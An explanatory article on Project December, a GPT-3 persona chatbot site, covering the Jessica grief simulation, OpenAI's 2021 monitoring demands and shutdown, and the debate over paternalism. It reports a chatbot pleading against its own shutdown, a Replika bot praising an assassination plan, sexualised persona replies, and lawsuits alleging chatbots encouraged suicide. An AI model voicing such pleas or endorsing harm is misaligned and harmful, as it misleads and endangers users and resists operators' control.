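# OpenAI's 2021 shutdown of Project December, Jason Rohrer's GPT-3 chatbot

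## How Project December worked, and who used it

On the website Project December, anyone could pay a few dollars to talk with a chatbot or write their own chatbot character. The site opened in September 2020, and for a year it was one of the few places where the public could hold an open-ended conversation with GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. In September 2021 the site's creator lost access to GPT-3 after he refused OpenAI's demand that he monitor his users' chats and limit their content.

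Jason Rohrer, who created Project December, is an independent game designer in California. He had released 19 games since 2004, most of them almost entirely his own work. One of them, *Passage* (2007), a five-minute game about mortality and marriage, is in the permanent collection of the Museum of Modern Art. Rohrer told the programming podcast CodeNewbie in 2021 that he had studied artificial intelligence at university and had come to think he would die without ever talking to a sentient machine.

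### From text completion to conversation

GPT-3 takes a piece of text and returns a likely continuation. Given the first lines of a recipe, for example, it writes the rest. OpenAI built it by having a neural network predict the next word in about half a trillion words of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and adjusting the network whenever a prediction was wrong. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2.

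For Rohrer the more important difference was where the two models ran. OpenAI had eventually published GPT-2, and anyone with a graphics card costing $7,000 to $10,000 could run a copy. GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's servers. From June 2020 selected testers could use it through an API, which let outside developers send text to the model and get text back without having a copy of it. OpenAI (2020), in *OpenAI API*, gave three reasons for this arrangement: selling access would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and the company could respond to misuse more easily than if it had released the model. By late September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access, according to *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2020). Rohrer instead used a login that a Twitter follower lent him, as Jason Fagone (2021) reported in *The Jessica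 Simulation*, a long story for the San Francisco Chronicle.

In one of his early literary experiments, Rohrer asked GPT-2 for a novel in the style of Thomas Pynchon and got some good sentences before the text drifted off topic. He said a recipe for banana cream pie might begin sensibly and end with a ground-up mouse. Short turns fixed much of this, because a person typing every couple of sentences keeps bringing the text back to the subject.

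To create a persona on Project December, a user wrote an introductory paragraph describing the persona and the situation, and one sample line in the persona's voice. At the start, this seed text was all that defined the persona, which the site called a "matrix". When the user typed a message, Rohrer's code added it to the end of the seed text and sent the whole block to GPT-3, which continued it with a plausible reply from the persona. The code tidied the reply, displayed it and added it to the block. GPT-3 kept nothing between messages, so a persona could refer back to what a user had typed only because the code resent the growing transcript each time. Users therefore also shaped their bots by talking to them, and after an hour most of the text steering GPT-3 came from the conversation rather than the seed text.

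GPT-3 accepted only a limited length of text, so Project December had to drop the oldest dialogue once a chat exceeded that limit. A persona could usually repeat a user's name a few sentences after the user gave it, but not ten minutes later.

GPT-3 also tended to continue past the persona's reply and write the user's next line, because it had been trained on written dialogue that included both speakers. Rohrer's code filtered out these invented lines. The model could also get stuck in loops. If a character had answered "I don't know" twice, a third "I don't know" became more likely, because repetitive text usually stays repetitive. Rohrer therefore barred each persona from repeating its own last line or the user's.

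The last setting was temperature, which governs how the software picks among the model's guesses. GPT-3 gives a probability to each of about 50,000 candidates for the next word. Rohrer's example was a hungry person who goes to the kitchen and peels a piece of fruit. Suppose banana gets 50%, orange 25% and apple 12%. At a temperature of 0 the software always picks banana, while at 1 it draws at random according to the probabilities, so banana comes up half the time. In general, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so at 2 banana is about 1.4 times as likely as orange instead of twice. Rohrer set Project December to 1.0, so the same seed text and greeting would lead to a different conversation each time, and perhaps to what felt like a different character.

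A few lines of seed text were enough to define a character. Rohrer built two personas, Samantha and C41N, that ran on the same GPT-3 with the same code around it and differed only in that text. He wrote Samantha, named after the AI assistant in the film *Her*, as a warm companion who wants to be a friend, and C41N as a villain who thinks of people as cockroaches standing in his way. When a friend asked whether he could make a persona that suffered, Rohrer changed a few words and got one that begged for release and called him a monster. He found it hard to believe that a few words could create real suffering, but he still found the exercise creepy.

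This matters to the dispute with OpenAI because there was no separate C41N program that anyone could ban while leaving Samantha alone. Restricting personas on a service like this one means restricting what users may type into two text fields, and enforcing that requires checking either what they type or what the chatbot replies.

### Credits, and why the bots died

OpenAI charged for both the text sent to the model and the text it generated. Rohrer recalled the price as roughly 6 cents per thousand words. At that rate, a 20-word reply to a 500-word transcript costs about 3 cents, mostly for the transcript, and each reply costs more as the chat gets longer. Rohrer knew that the creator of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on the same models, had often faced computing bills of $20,000 a month while offering free demos, and he wanted to avoid similar bills.

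Users paid in advance. An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits. GPT-2 used one credit for a short reply and two or three for a reply of a few sentences, while GPT-3 used credits six times as fast. The $5 therefore bought about 1,000 short replies from GPT-2 or about 166 from GPT-3.

Users had to decide how many credits to give a bot before the chat began, and could not add more later. Rohrer did not want people to watch their money go with each line, or to finish a conversation and find it had cost them 500 credits, so he presented the budget as the bot's remaining life, which counted down from 100%. At about 20%, visual static began to cover the bot's words and a red warning appeared that the matrix was dying. Soon afterwards the chat closed permanently. Buying a new bot with the same seed text did not bring the old one back, because the temperature setting made replies vary and the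 new bot started with an empty transcript.

Some users asked for a way to add credits to a dying bot. Rohrer liked the lack of control and instead gave them a "kill" command, which ended a dull chat early, returned the unused credits and let the bot produce one last line. The site imitated a 1982 computer terminal belonging to an invented firm, Rhinehold Data Systems. It greeted the customer as a professor and explained almost nothing. Alex Mitchell (2022), in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, argues that this awkward design encouraged people to think about the technology, whereas AI Dungeon hid its strangeness by letting players rewrite any line they disliked. The argument rests on the design and a Reddit discussion among users, so it is stronger evidence of what the design encouraged than of how most people used the site.

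Rohrer had offered the service mainly as entertainment. In *Project December is out now* (2020), posted on the forum of one of his games on 3 September, he promised a conversation partner that was creative, emotional and above all funny, but warned that it got the simplest facts wrong. The engine he described had come out about nine months earlier, which fits GPT-2. Later in September, users could choose between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Early testers had already created personas for HAL, a sheep, Loki, Lucifer and Rohrer himself, and one user later built about 125. Neither Rohrer nor anyone else seems to have planned for the way Joshua Barbeau used the service.

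### The Jessica Simulation

Barbeau was a 33-year-old freelance writer who lived alone in Bradford, Ontario. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died in December 2012, aged 23, after her transplanted liver failed. He had attended a grief group, where the therapist asked members to write letters to the dead as though someone would read them. He wrote several but got no replies, and could not keep up the pretence. Fagone told Apple News that Barbeau later saw the chatbot as a continuation of that exercise, this time with replies.

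Joshua Barbeau found Project December in September 2020 and tried the built-in personas first. He found that the Shakespeare bot rambled and Samantha was too clingy. He then made a Spock bot from a few lines of an old *Star Trek* episode, and it worked well enough to give him the idea of simulating a real person. At around 3 a.m. on 24 September, he chose some of Jessica Pereira's old messages for the sample line and spent an hour writing the introductory paragraph. It gave the dates of her birth and death, described her as a free spirit who believed in astrology and numerology, and said that she loved him very much. It also included the sentence "This conversation is between grief-stricken Joshua and Jessica's ghost." He chose GPT-3 and gave the bot 1,000 credits.

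The first chat ran on and off for about ten hours, with breaks for sleep. Barbeau was sceptical at first, typing that he was not really talking to Pereira and had put her memories and mannerisms into a computer simulation. He then told the bot that it was a ghost and that the explanation was magic. It replied that it didn't like magic, though Pereira had adored it. But when he asked where she felt she was, the bot answered "Everywhere and nowhere", which struck him as exactly like her. He gave her the family news and told her about the high-school diploma he had obtained in her name. After two hours he was crying. When he typed that he still felt lost because she wasn't there holding him, the bot asked whether he couldn't hold himself, which he thought was typical of her humour. Before falling asleep he typed that he believed she was really there.

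The bot made many mistakes. It referred to Pereira's youngest sister as "our daughter", and when Barbeau asked about childhood nicknames, it made up three, including "General Skankapop". It claimed to have spoken the day before to Pereira's father, who had died in 2019. Barbeau gently corrected the mistakes and carried on. They reminded him of Pereira's last months, when illness had left her confused.

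It is hard to say how much of Pereira was in the replies. The Chronicle's story credits the bot with accurate details that Barbeau had not supplied, but the passage it quotes is weak evidence of this. Barbeau wrote that Pereira loved walking, and the bot agreed. He mentioned that she listened to the rapper DMX, and the bot added Tupac, which was correct but an unsurprising guess for a program that predicts the next word. The seed text called her a ghost, which gave the bot a prompt for its ghostly answers. In Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*, an annotated edition of the story, Fagone, who wrote it, said that the likeness might be coincidence, or that Barbeau might unconsciously have steered the bot towards what he wanted to hear, though he also saw evidence that it had picked up her verbal tics. Rohrer thought the output was typical for someone who had learned to write good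 seed text. Barbeau's sample was short, while beginners tended to paste in far too much, which produced a bot that gave speeches.

The evidence that the conversations took place is much stronger. Barbeau gave the Chronicle image files exported from the site, and Rohrer judged that they looked genuine. Fagone did not think this conclusive, since Barbeau might have been good with Photoshop. With Barbeau's permission, Rohrer then released account details that he did not ordinarily look at, including the date Barbeau created the bot and the last 200 words of the most recent chat, which the site still held. Those words matched the images down to the punctuation. The match covers only the end of one chat, and the evidence for the long September transcript is the export format and the account records, but everything Fagone could check agreed with what Barbeau had told him. Fagone also made his own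 bots to see whether such exchanges were possible. A simulation of the television cook Ina Garten gave him a workable dinner recipe from what he had in the fridge, but other bots rambled or got stuck.

The first chat had used up 45% of the bot's life, or about $2.25 in credits. Barbeau had already watched a Samantha bot plead for its life as the screen broke up, and he did not want to see that happen with a bot named after Pereira, so he rationed the rest. The second chat lasted a few minutes. The third was on her birthday, 28 September, and he went back another evening after a quarrel with friends. The Chronicle's account ends with a chat of about 20 minutes on 3 March 2021, the day after his own birthday, when the bot had 33% of its life remaining.

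By then Barbeau felt calmer, and the guilt he had carried for eight years at having outlived Jessica was fading. He gave the chats some of the credit. *Project December* (Felton, 2021) collects the remarks he made on Reddit after the story came out. He said that the bot had brought back memories he thought he had lost, that it "could never replace the real Jessica", and that with under 10% of its life left he felt no need to use it again. This is one man's account of his own recovery, with no clinician involved and nothing to compare it with, so it can't show that such a bot would help anyone else. Another user who copied the experiment by making a bot of a dead relative reported poorer replies. But Barbeau's account is evidence against the assumption that anyone who builds such a bot must be deceived by it or unable to stop using it.

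Jessica Pereira's family learned of the bot only when the Chronicle asked Barbeau for an interview. He had already posted part of the transcript on Reddit, using a pseudonym and omitting her surname. The family consented to the story. Jessica's mother, Karen, was glad if the chats had comforted him, but she avoided the transcript and did not want to talk to the bot, saying, "I know it's not her." Michaela, the youngest sister, still counted him as family. Amanda, the middle sister, read the transcript and recognised something of Jessica's texting style and bubbly personality. She doubted that this was a healthy way to cope with a death, and asked what would happen to a grieving user if the bot became unavailable.

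Rohrer's wife objected for a different reason. She worried that a business selling such conversations would exploit grief, though she did not say that Barbeau had done anything wrong. She had thought of simulating the dead a month before Rohrer showed her Barbeau's transcript, but had kept the idea to herself because she knew he would try it. Rohrer answered that the business would at least be honest, unlike a medium, because customers would know throughout that the dead person was a simulation.

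The Chronicle published the story on 23 July 2021. Many readers were horrified, and some asked that nobody ever bring them back as a chatbot, while others wrote to Barbeau about people they had lost. Fagone told Nieman Storyboard that, before publication, Barbeau had asked him to cut one sentence from the seed text because he worried that strangers would paste the text into the site and create their own Jessica chatbots.

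## OpenAI's rules, its demands and the loss of access

In 2021 a developer with access to GPT-3 could experiment with it privately but needed OpenAI's approval before offering a product to the public. Approval was hard to get for chatbots. Project December had been open for six months when OpenAI added detailed conditions to its rules.

### Review before launch

Developers applied on an online form called the Pre-Launch Review Request, which OpenAI has since replaced. The surviving copy is undated, but it refers to the "use-case guidelines", a name OpenAI dropped on 15 November 2021, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). The wording is therefore probably close to what a developer would have seen at the time of the dispute.

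Applicants confirmed that they had read the guidelines and described their product in no more than five lines. They had to send a video of it working, up to two minutes long per feature, that included at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI also asked who the customers were, how much text a user could enter and the model could return, and how large an allowance the product needed. It quoted about $60 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest version of GPT-3, close to the price Rohrer remembered.

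The most important question for a chatbot was about reducing risk. OpenAI suggested that an answer might cover rate limits, content filters, ways of confining the model to a set purpose, people checking the output, monitoring, the handling of personal information, the data collected on users, and a notice that the text came from an AI. These were examples, so applicants did not have to adopt them all. OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

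A developer quoted the guidelines' section on chatbots in *Safety guidance*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI occasionally approved bots for social conversation other than companionship, if the developer kept very tight control of topics and responses. One test was whether the developer could reliably hold the bot to "strictly X, Y, and Z topics". For companionship bots, OpenAI prohibited "non-platonic" ones, meaning flirtatious, romantic or sexual ones, and held general friendship bots with open-ended topics to "the very high bar outlined at the top of this section".

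This left developers less room than it seems to, because the standard at the top of the section included reliable limits on what the bot would discuss, and an open-ended bot by definition has none. A developer could satisfy both requirements only by building a chatbot friend that would talk about many things and dependably refuse the rest, which was very hard to do with GPT-3.

OpenAI's staff did not describe the rule consistently. The developer who started the thread was working on an open-ended chatbot called Raven, and an employee posting as Adam-OpenAI replied that "today open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case". Another participant asked whether that meant a complete ban or just a very high bar, and Raven's developer answered by quoting the guidelines. A later reply, apparently from the same employee, was less strict. It said the bar would be high for a bot that could talk about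 anything, because the developer would have to keep it out of harmful, spammy or unsafe conversations. The answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, a question and answer on the same forum, was no, because users might become attached, misuse the bot or rely on it for medical or legal advice. Raven's developer decided to keep the bot as a research project for the foreseeable future.

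OpenAI was also changing its rules. It added its detailed case-by-case requirements on 12 March 2021 and revised the document twice more that year. In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that new, seemingly arbitrary rules prohibited a half-finished application. The reply listed risks from OpenAI's documentation and said the company was allowing only chatbots with "a clear business or user-value purpose".

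### Project December against the rules

Project December's use of GPT-3 was a problem even before anyone looked at what its bots said. Rohrer had borrowed a login to GPT-3's private testing programme that he "wasn't supposed to have", according to the Chronicle's story, which Nieman Storyboard reprinted. He then used the login to run a paid service that anyone could join.

Rohrer may later have had his own account. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), he asked OpenAI for more capacity in the summer of 2021, which would be odd for someone using another person's login. The Next Web (2021) wrote that OpenAI had decided not to renew his access, which also suggests the account was in his name. But neither outlet reported when or how he might have got such an account, and the Chronicle mentioned only the borrowed one.

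OpenAI's approval of an account would not have covered the website, and there is no sign that OpenAI ever approved the website itself. Rohrer told CodeNewbie in August 2021 that he had managed to do what he did only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

Rohrer has a partial defence, because OpenAI's detailed requirements date from March 2021, six months after the site opened. OpenAI's changelog begins only in February 2021, so it is unclear what the company required of a chatbot at the site's opening. But he kept selling GPT-3 conversations after March, and the complaint on the forum suggests that OpenAI applied new rules to work already under way.

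Under the 2021 guidelines, Samantha was a general friendship bot with open-ended topics, so she fell under the "very high bar". Most of the other personas fit the guidelines even less well. Rohrer had built one that simulated the mind of God, and users could create any character they liked, so nobody could have listed the site's topics. But the site arguably had a "clear business or user-value purpose", since people were paying to be entertained and seemed to enjoy it.

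The ban on non-platonic bots was also a problem. Rohrer wrote Samantha as a friend but did little to keep her platonic. On CodeNewbie, he read out a chat in which he had told her that a Christian friend thought she had no soul. Samantha called this liberating, and when he asked what it left her free to do, she said she could have sex with her friends. Rohrer removed that line before sending the chat to the Christian friend. Joshua Barbeau's bot also broke the rule. It spoke as his fiancée and told him that it loved him, so a literal reading of "romantic" would have ruled out the site's most admired conversation.

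Project December did better on some of the safeguards listed in the review form. Its users knew they were talking to an AI, and many had written the persona themselves. The credit system worked as a rough rate limit, although users could always buy more credits. Rohrer's filters tidied the dialogue, but he described nothing that would catch racist or sexual text. He did not monitor chats either. Fagone told Nieman Storyboard that Rohrer normally left the site's stored records unread to protect users' privacy.

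Rohrer was more casual away from the site. He once connected the software to text messaging, created a persona based on the actor Ryan Gosling that had a crush on his wife, and gave it her number without telling her. She soon guessed that it was an AI. Although this was a family joke, the bot flirted while imitating a real person, wasn't disclosed as an AI, and took him very little work to make.

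Filling in the form would not have solved much, because a two-minute video could show how Samantha dealt with one improper question but not what strangers would type into the two text fields. To get approval, Rohrer would probably have had to moderate those fields or the replies, or else offer only fixed personas.

### July to September 2021

The Chronicle published its story on 23 July 2021, and Rohrer announced 40 days later that OpenAI was ending his access. Futurism dated the story to July 2020, which is impossible because Project December did not open until September 2020. The wrong date makes it look as if OpenAI tolerated the publicity for more than a year.

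OpenAI's press office knew that a story was coming because the Chronicle had asked for an interview, but a spokesperson made nobody available. It is unclear what the company knew about Rohrer's site at that point. According to Futurism, which drew on an interview Rohrer gave to the technology news site The Register, he contacted OpenAI himself to ask for more capacity as the story brought Project December to wide attention. Within days of the Chronicle story's publication, OpenAI told him it was concerned that people could train bots to be racist or overtly sexual. The second concern was well founded, since The Register found that Samantha could be sexual.

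In the CodeNewbie interview, recorded in August, Rohrer described the site as "on the chopping block". OpenAI had warned him that he more or less had to halt operations. To continue, he would have to monitor conversations, record all of them and flag some. He called this a gross violation of privacy and did not want to do it. He said OpenAI had given him examples of what it feared, such as a depressed user asking the bot whether to commit suicide and being told yes, or a voter asking it which candidate to choose. He found the voter example silly.

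Futurism describes the demands slightly differently, reporting that OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project or close it, and that its terms included an automated monitoring tool. Software that scans for forbidden content and keeps nothing else is much less intrusive than a permanent record of every chat, but it is unclear which of the two OpenAI wanted. Both descriptions come from Rohrer, and neither covers how long he would have had to keep the records or who would have read them.

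Rohrer refused, and on 1 September he posted on Twitter a screenshot of an email from OpenAI, which he called Samantha's "death sentence". He wrote that he had never dealt with "such a group of unimaginative, uncurious people". Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduced the post and described a second image, of the chat in which he broke the news to Samantha. He told her that he had some really bad news and was scared to share it, and she offered to listen like a good friend. When he explained that OpenAI, which ran the software behind her, had decided to shut her down, she replied, "Nooooo! Why are they doing this to me? I will never understand humans."

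Futurism put that reply directly under its headline. One would expect such a reply from a text generator that had just received a description of a warm, talkative companion, followed by news of her death. Rohrer had got a similar plea earlier by changing a few words of seed text.

An opinion piece in The Next Web on 10 September disagreed with Rohrer, arguing that OpenAI did not show a lack of curiosity by declining to support a "silly little snake oil project".

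The next day Rohrer urged anyone planning to build on the GPT-3 API to stop, saying OpenAI would callously destroy their life's work. He claimed that the company was now searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that used it, and that even he could no longer talk to her.

OpenAI could have run such a search, because any site running Samantha on GPT-3 had to send her text to the company's servers. But Rohrer offered no evidence in the post, and Gadgets 360, which repeated the claim, named no other developer who had lost an account. Samantha is a common name, so a search for it would have turned up many unrelated applications. Either OpenAI's staff checked the matches before closing any accounts, or the claim was exaggerated. The claim also suggests that somebody had been running Samantha through another account after the cutoff, though Rohrer did not say who.

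The email is the best evidence in the dispute, because Rohrer published an image of it. He is the only source for most of the rest, including the request for capacity, the concerns that OpenAI raised, its exact demands and the reasons for them. OpenAI did not respond to The Register's request for comment, so it is unknown whether the company offered him a compromise, or whether anyone there objected to the borrowed login, which would have been reason enough to end his access.

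Still, Rohrer's account of the demands is believable. He gave it in August, before he lost access, and he had little reason to invent requirements that resemble items on OpenAI's form. The claim about the search has no similar support.

The reported grounds for the shutdown were racist and sexual personas and Rohrer's refusal to monitor. Rohrer did not allege that OpenAI objected to simulating the dead, and the passages on companionship bots that developers quoted on the forum did not mention the dead. Headlines such as Futurism's suggested a link between the shutdown and Barbeau's bot, and Barbeau's story brought the attention that started the dispute.

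### Project December after GPT-3

Project December still had other models after losing GPT-3. It had offered GPT-2 from the beginning, and by August 2021 Rohrer had added GPT-J, an open-source competitor to GPT-3 from the group EleutherAI. OpenAI had no control over GPT-J. Fagone told Nieman Storyboard that GPT-J was not quite as good as GPT-3 but already better than GPT-2, and that Project December could use it as its main engine if OpenAI shut Rohrer out completely. Rohrer had read that EleutherAI left the proceedings of the US Congress out of the training text because some of the old speeches were racist, and he thought this would make the model less able to play historical characters.

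Futurism reported that Samantha kept running on weaker models after the cutoff, until Rohrer decided to shut her down himself. When he said on 11 September that he could no longer talk to her, he must have meant either the GPT-3 version or that he had already shut her down. None of these reports covers what happened to customers' half-used GPT-3 bots, or whether Rohrer refunded the credits.

OpenAI soon loosened the system that Rohrer had bypassed. On 18 November 2021, eleven weeks after he posted the email, it dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, so developers in supported countries no longer needed to borrow a login (OpenAI, 2021). The company still reviewed applications before they went live, and on the same day it tightened its content rules, adding a ban on adult material. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. Two weeks later it ended the registration of applications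 and relied on its own automated and manual monitoring instead. The policies in force since 20 November 2026 require prior approval for services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for an application merely because it runs on one. If Rohrer had launched Project December in 2023, he would not have needed a stranger's login or prior approval, but he would still have had to follow the content rules.

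Rohrer kept the site open and changed how he sold it. By 2024 the service was no longer known mainly as entertainment. Introducing the documentary *Eternal You*, the Sundance Institute (2024) described Project December as software for communicating with a virtual version of a dead person. It quoted a user, Christi, who had used the service to check on her first love: "I wanted to see if he was okay." On his own website, Rohrer was by then inviting visitors to talk to "the world's most sophisticated AI" and to "Simulate the dead". He had not foreseen that use, and his wife had hoped he would not turn it into a business. When he last updated that page, on 2 December 2024, he listed the service as available but named neither a price nor the model behind it. There is no later dated evidence that it was still on sale.

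## May a supplier limit what adults do with a chatbot?

Rohrer objected to OpenAI's demands on principle. On CodeNewbie, he said OpenAI was policing how people enjoyed its software, as though a private chat could put "moral pollution into the world". He thought it was ridiculous for anyone to act as "morality police" over what people type into their own computers.

### Paternalism and its neighbours

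Philosophers would call this a complaint about paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes it will make them better off.

OpenAI's rules restricted Rohrer but were meant to protect his users. The encyclopedia calls this "impure" paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers, who know and accept the risk. A ban on air pollution also restricts manufacturers, but it isn't paternalistic because it prevents harm to others, the neighbours who never agreed to breathe the pollution.

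Refusing to supply something may not interfere with anybody's liberty. The encyclopedia describes a father who doesn't trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. Since the child had no legal claim to the money, it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. Rohrer's users had no claim on GPT-3 either. OpenAI was closer to a bar that won't serve a customer than to a state that bans alcohol, and companies can ordinarily choose their customers. But a company that is free to refuse may still do so for bad reasons, and a refusal is a greater loss to people when nobody else sells the same thing.

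How much a supplier should interfere also depends on what the user knows. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him go. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even if he knows. Telling users that a chatbot invents facts is soft paternalism at most. Forbidding an adult to flirt with a program he knows is a program is hard paternalism if the aim is to protect him.

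A limit meant only to stop something distasteful is moralism, which condemns conduct as wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. Rohrer suspected OpenAI of moralism. A friend of his had compared tormenting a chatbot to cutting up a mannequin with a chainsaw in the woods, which would be creepy but not wrong if you owned the mannequin.

### Consenting adults

Rohrer argued that his users were consenting adults, that nobody else took part in the conversation, and that any harm was either remote or something the user had chosen. He told The Register that the idea of these chatbots being dangerous seemed "laughable", and he called OpenAI's worry about users taking a bot's advice on suicide or voting "a hyper-moral stance".

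Rohrer's users knew they were talking to software, but that doesn't mean they agreed to everything it might say. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, listed harmful outputs: false information about health or safety, racist or sexist persuasion, encouragement of gambling, drug use or self-harm, and incitement to violence. A developer in the thread had built a general-knowledge bot on GPT-3 without content filters. It gave good answers about where to go in Hawaii, but when he asked whether it was racist to use a particular racist word, it answered no, even after he rephrased the question.

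This developer asked a factual question and got a wrong and ugly answer, unlike a writer who asks for racist lines for a villain. Rohrer's launch post had warned that the bots got simple facts wrong. That warning would probably satisfy a soft paternalist if the conversation were about holidays, but it is a poor safeguard for a user who asks whether his symptoms are a medical emergency, which was one of OpenAI's examples.

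Suicide is an even harder case for Rohrer's argument, and he granted on the podcast that the example was horrible. A depressed person's choice may not be voluntary in the sense that soft paternalism requires. According to the encyclopedia, people who know they are prone to depression might also agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide. This is a good reason to interrupt a conversation about suicide, but a weak reason to take Samantha away from everybody else.

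Later lawsuits make "laughable" hard to defend. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In one, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, was fighting a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The suit alleges that a bot playing a *Game of Thrones* character had sexually abused him in their chats and urged him to take his own life.

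These allegations don't establish that a chatbot caused a death. Both boys were minors, whom Rohrer's argument didn't cover, though 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* also mentions accusations involving adults. Raine was using a general-purpose assistant, so a rule against companionship bots would not have applied.

Rohrer described no check that his users were adults, and a $5 payment is weak evidence of age. OpenAI later faced the same difficulty. In January 2024 it banned GPTs (customised chatbots that users build inside ChatGPT) dedicated to romantic companionship. But in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "erotica for verified adults" by December, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". He also said that OpenAI was not the "moral police" (Fortune, 2025). Rohrer had told the company almost exactly the same thing four years earlier.

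OpenAI postponed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Its engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Advisers feared unhealthy attachments, and investors expected the feature to make little money. The company's software for guessing users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time, or more often according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

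OpenAI publicly accepted Rohrer's principle but then could not reliably determine whom it applied to. Limiting a chatbot because users might become attached to it is paternalistic, but keeping erotica from children is not, even when adults lose something as a result.

For minors, however, OpenAI tightened its restrictions. In August 2026 it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT with no romantic language and no implied feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Within two months the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested this version and found that its guardrails were not working as advertised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). If a company of OpenAI's size struggles to protect minors, it is hard to see how one game designer could have guaranteed that everyone talking to Samantha was an adult.

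### People outside the conversation

Three months after Rohrer lost GPT-3, Jaswant Singh Chail, a man in Britain, told a chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, which he tried and failed to do. He had joined the companion app Replika on 2 December 2021 and spent weeks talking to a bot called Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend. Document Journal (2023) quotes the bot as saying that it was "impressed", that the plan was "very wise", and that it loved him even though he was an assassin.

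Chail had already formed his intention before he talked to Sarai, and nobody can say whether he would have given up the plan if the bot had objected. But his case shows that a private chat can concern people other than the person typing. A bot written to be supportive will tend to support whatever the user brings to it, including plans that involve other people. The purpose of stopping that conversation would have been to protect the Queen, so it would not have been paternalistic.

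Six months after the shutdown, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had therefore capped the length of generated text, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations. Instead, OpenAI found other misuse that it had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and the "roleplaying of racist fantasies".

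The spam plainly harms other people, though a pay-by-the-line chat site would be an odd place to produce it. Racist role-play is much closer to what Project December allowed, but its harm is harder to identify. OpenAI's documentation warned that a bot might persuade users to believe harmful things about groups of people. A user who sets up a racist fantasy presumably holds some of those beliefs already. The role-play might still strengthen them, but OpenAI published no evidence on whether it does, and it didn't break down the "hundreds" by type of misuse. The report is good evidence that people used GPT-3 in this way, but weak evidence about the effects.

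A developer on OpenAI's forum answered the whole list of risks by arguing that a character in a game can't mislead anyone in a way that matters, and that violent talk belongs to the story. This argument works for C41N, whom nobody would consult about a medical problem. It works less well for Samantha, who was fictional but offered real friendship, or for Sarai, who was also a fictional character. The argument depends on whether the user lets the conversation affect the rest of his life, which neither the developer nor OpenAI can tell from the seed text.

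Rohrer also used fiction to argue against removing vile text from GPT-3's training data. He said the model could play anyone because it had learned from both vile and virtuous text. If everything Hitler wrote were removed, it couldn't play Hitler in an AI version of *Jojo Rabbit*, a comedy in which Hitler is a boy's imaginary friend. In his view, Samantha would never praise Hitler anyway because it wasn't in her character, and users could choose not to write racist characters.

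OpenAI drew the opposite lesson and regretted not filtering GPT-3's training text more aggressively. It wrote that developers "overwhelmingly" preferred its newer InstructGPT models, which were trained to follow instructions and were less likely to produce harmful text. That preference is some evidence that models can be made safer without becoming worse. But most developers wanted software that stayed on task, so it is little evidence of whether those models could still play a convincing villain. OpenAI also conceded that filtering can introduce harmful biases.

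### Publicity, and the lack of a rival

The same forum developer noticed that nothing on OpenAI's list of risks explained its ban on non-platonic bots, and concluded that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity from "creepy" replies. Elsewhere, though, OpenAI gave attachment as a reason for refusing open-ended bots. The investors who objected to erotica in 2026 were worried about the company's reputation, which makes his suspicion more plausible but doesn't prove what its staff were thinking in 2021.

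If OpenAI's only motive was to avoid bad publicity, Rohrer's charge of paternalism fails, because OpenAI was protecting itself. A company may do that, but it can't then claim to have been looking after Samantha's users.

Both sides had a stronger case because no other model equaled GPT-3. GPT-J was a weaker substitute, so OpenAI's decision removed an experience that Rohrer thought everyone should have the chance to try. For the same reason, it was one of the few times when a refusal could accomplish much. Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to run its product safety work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview, he said that when a rival later allowed some use without a safeguard, OpenAI's staff took it into account, because one more company allowing it would add little harm. Adler saw where this could lead if every company reasoned the same way.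 By October 2025, about 29 million people were using chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding, Fortune reported, so a refusal by OpenAI alone would no longer have kept many adults from finding one.

### Greene's objection

In *I can't believe I have to say this* (The Next Web, 2021), Tristan Greene did not object to consenting adults using chatbots. He wrote that if talking to a computer makes somebody feel better, that's great for them, and that a chatbot is about as good as a Ouija board for reaching the dead. He did object to what Rohrer told the public, including his remark about sentient machines that "if we're not here right now, we're as close as we've ever been".

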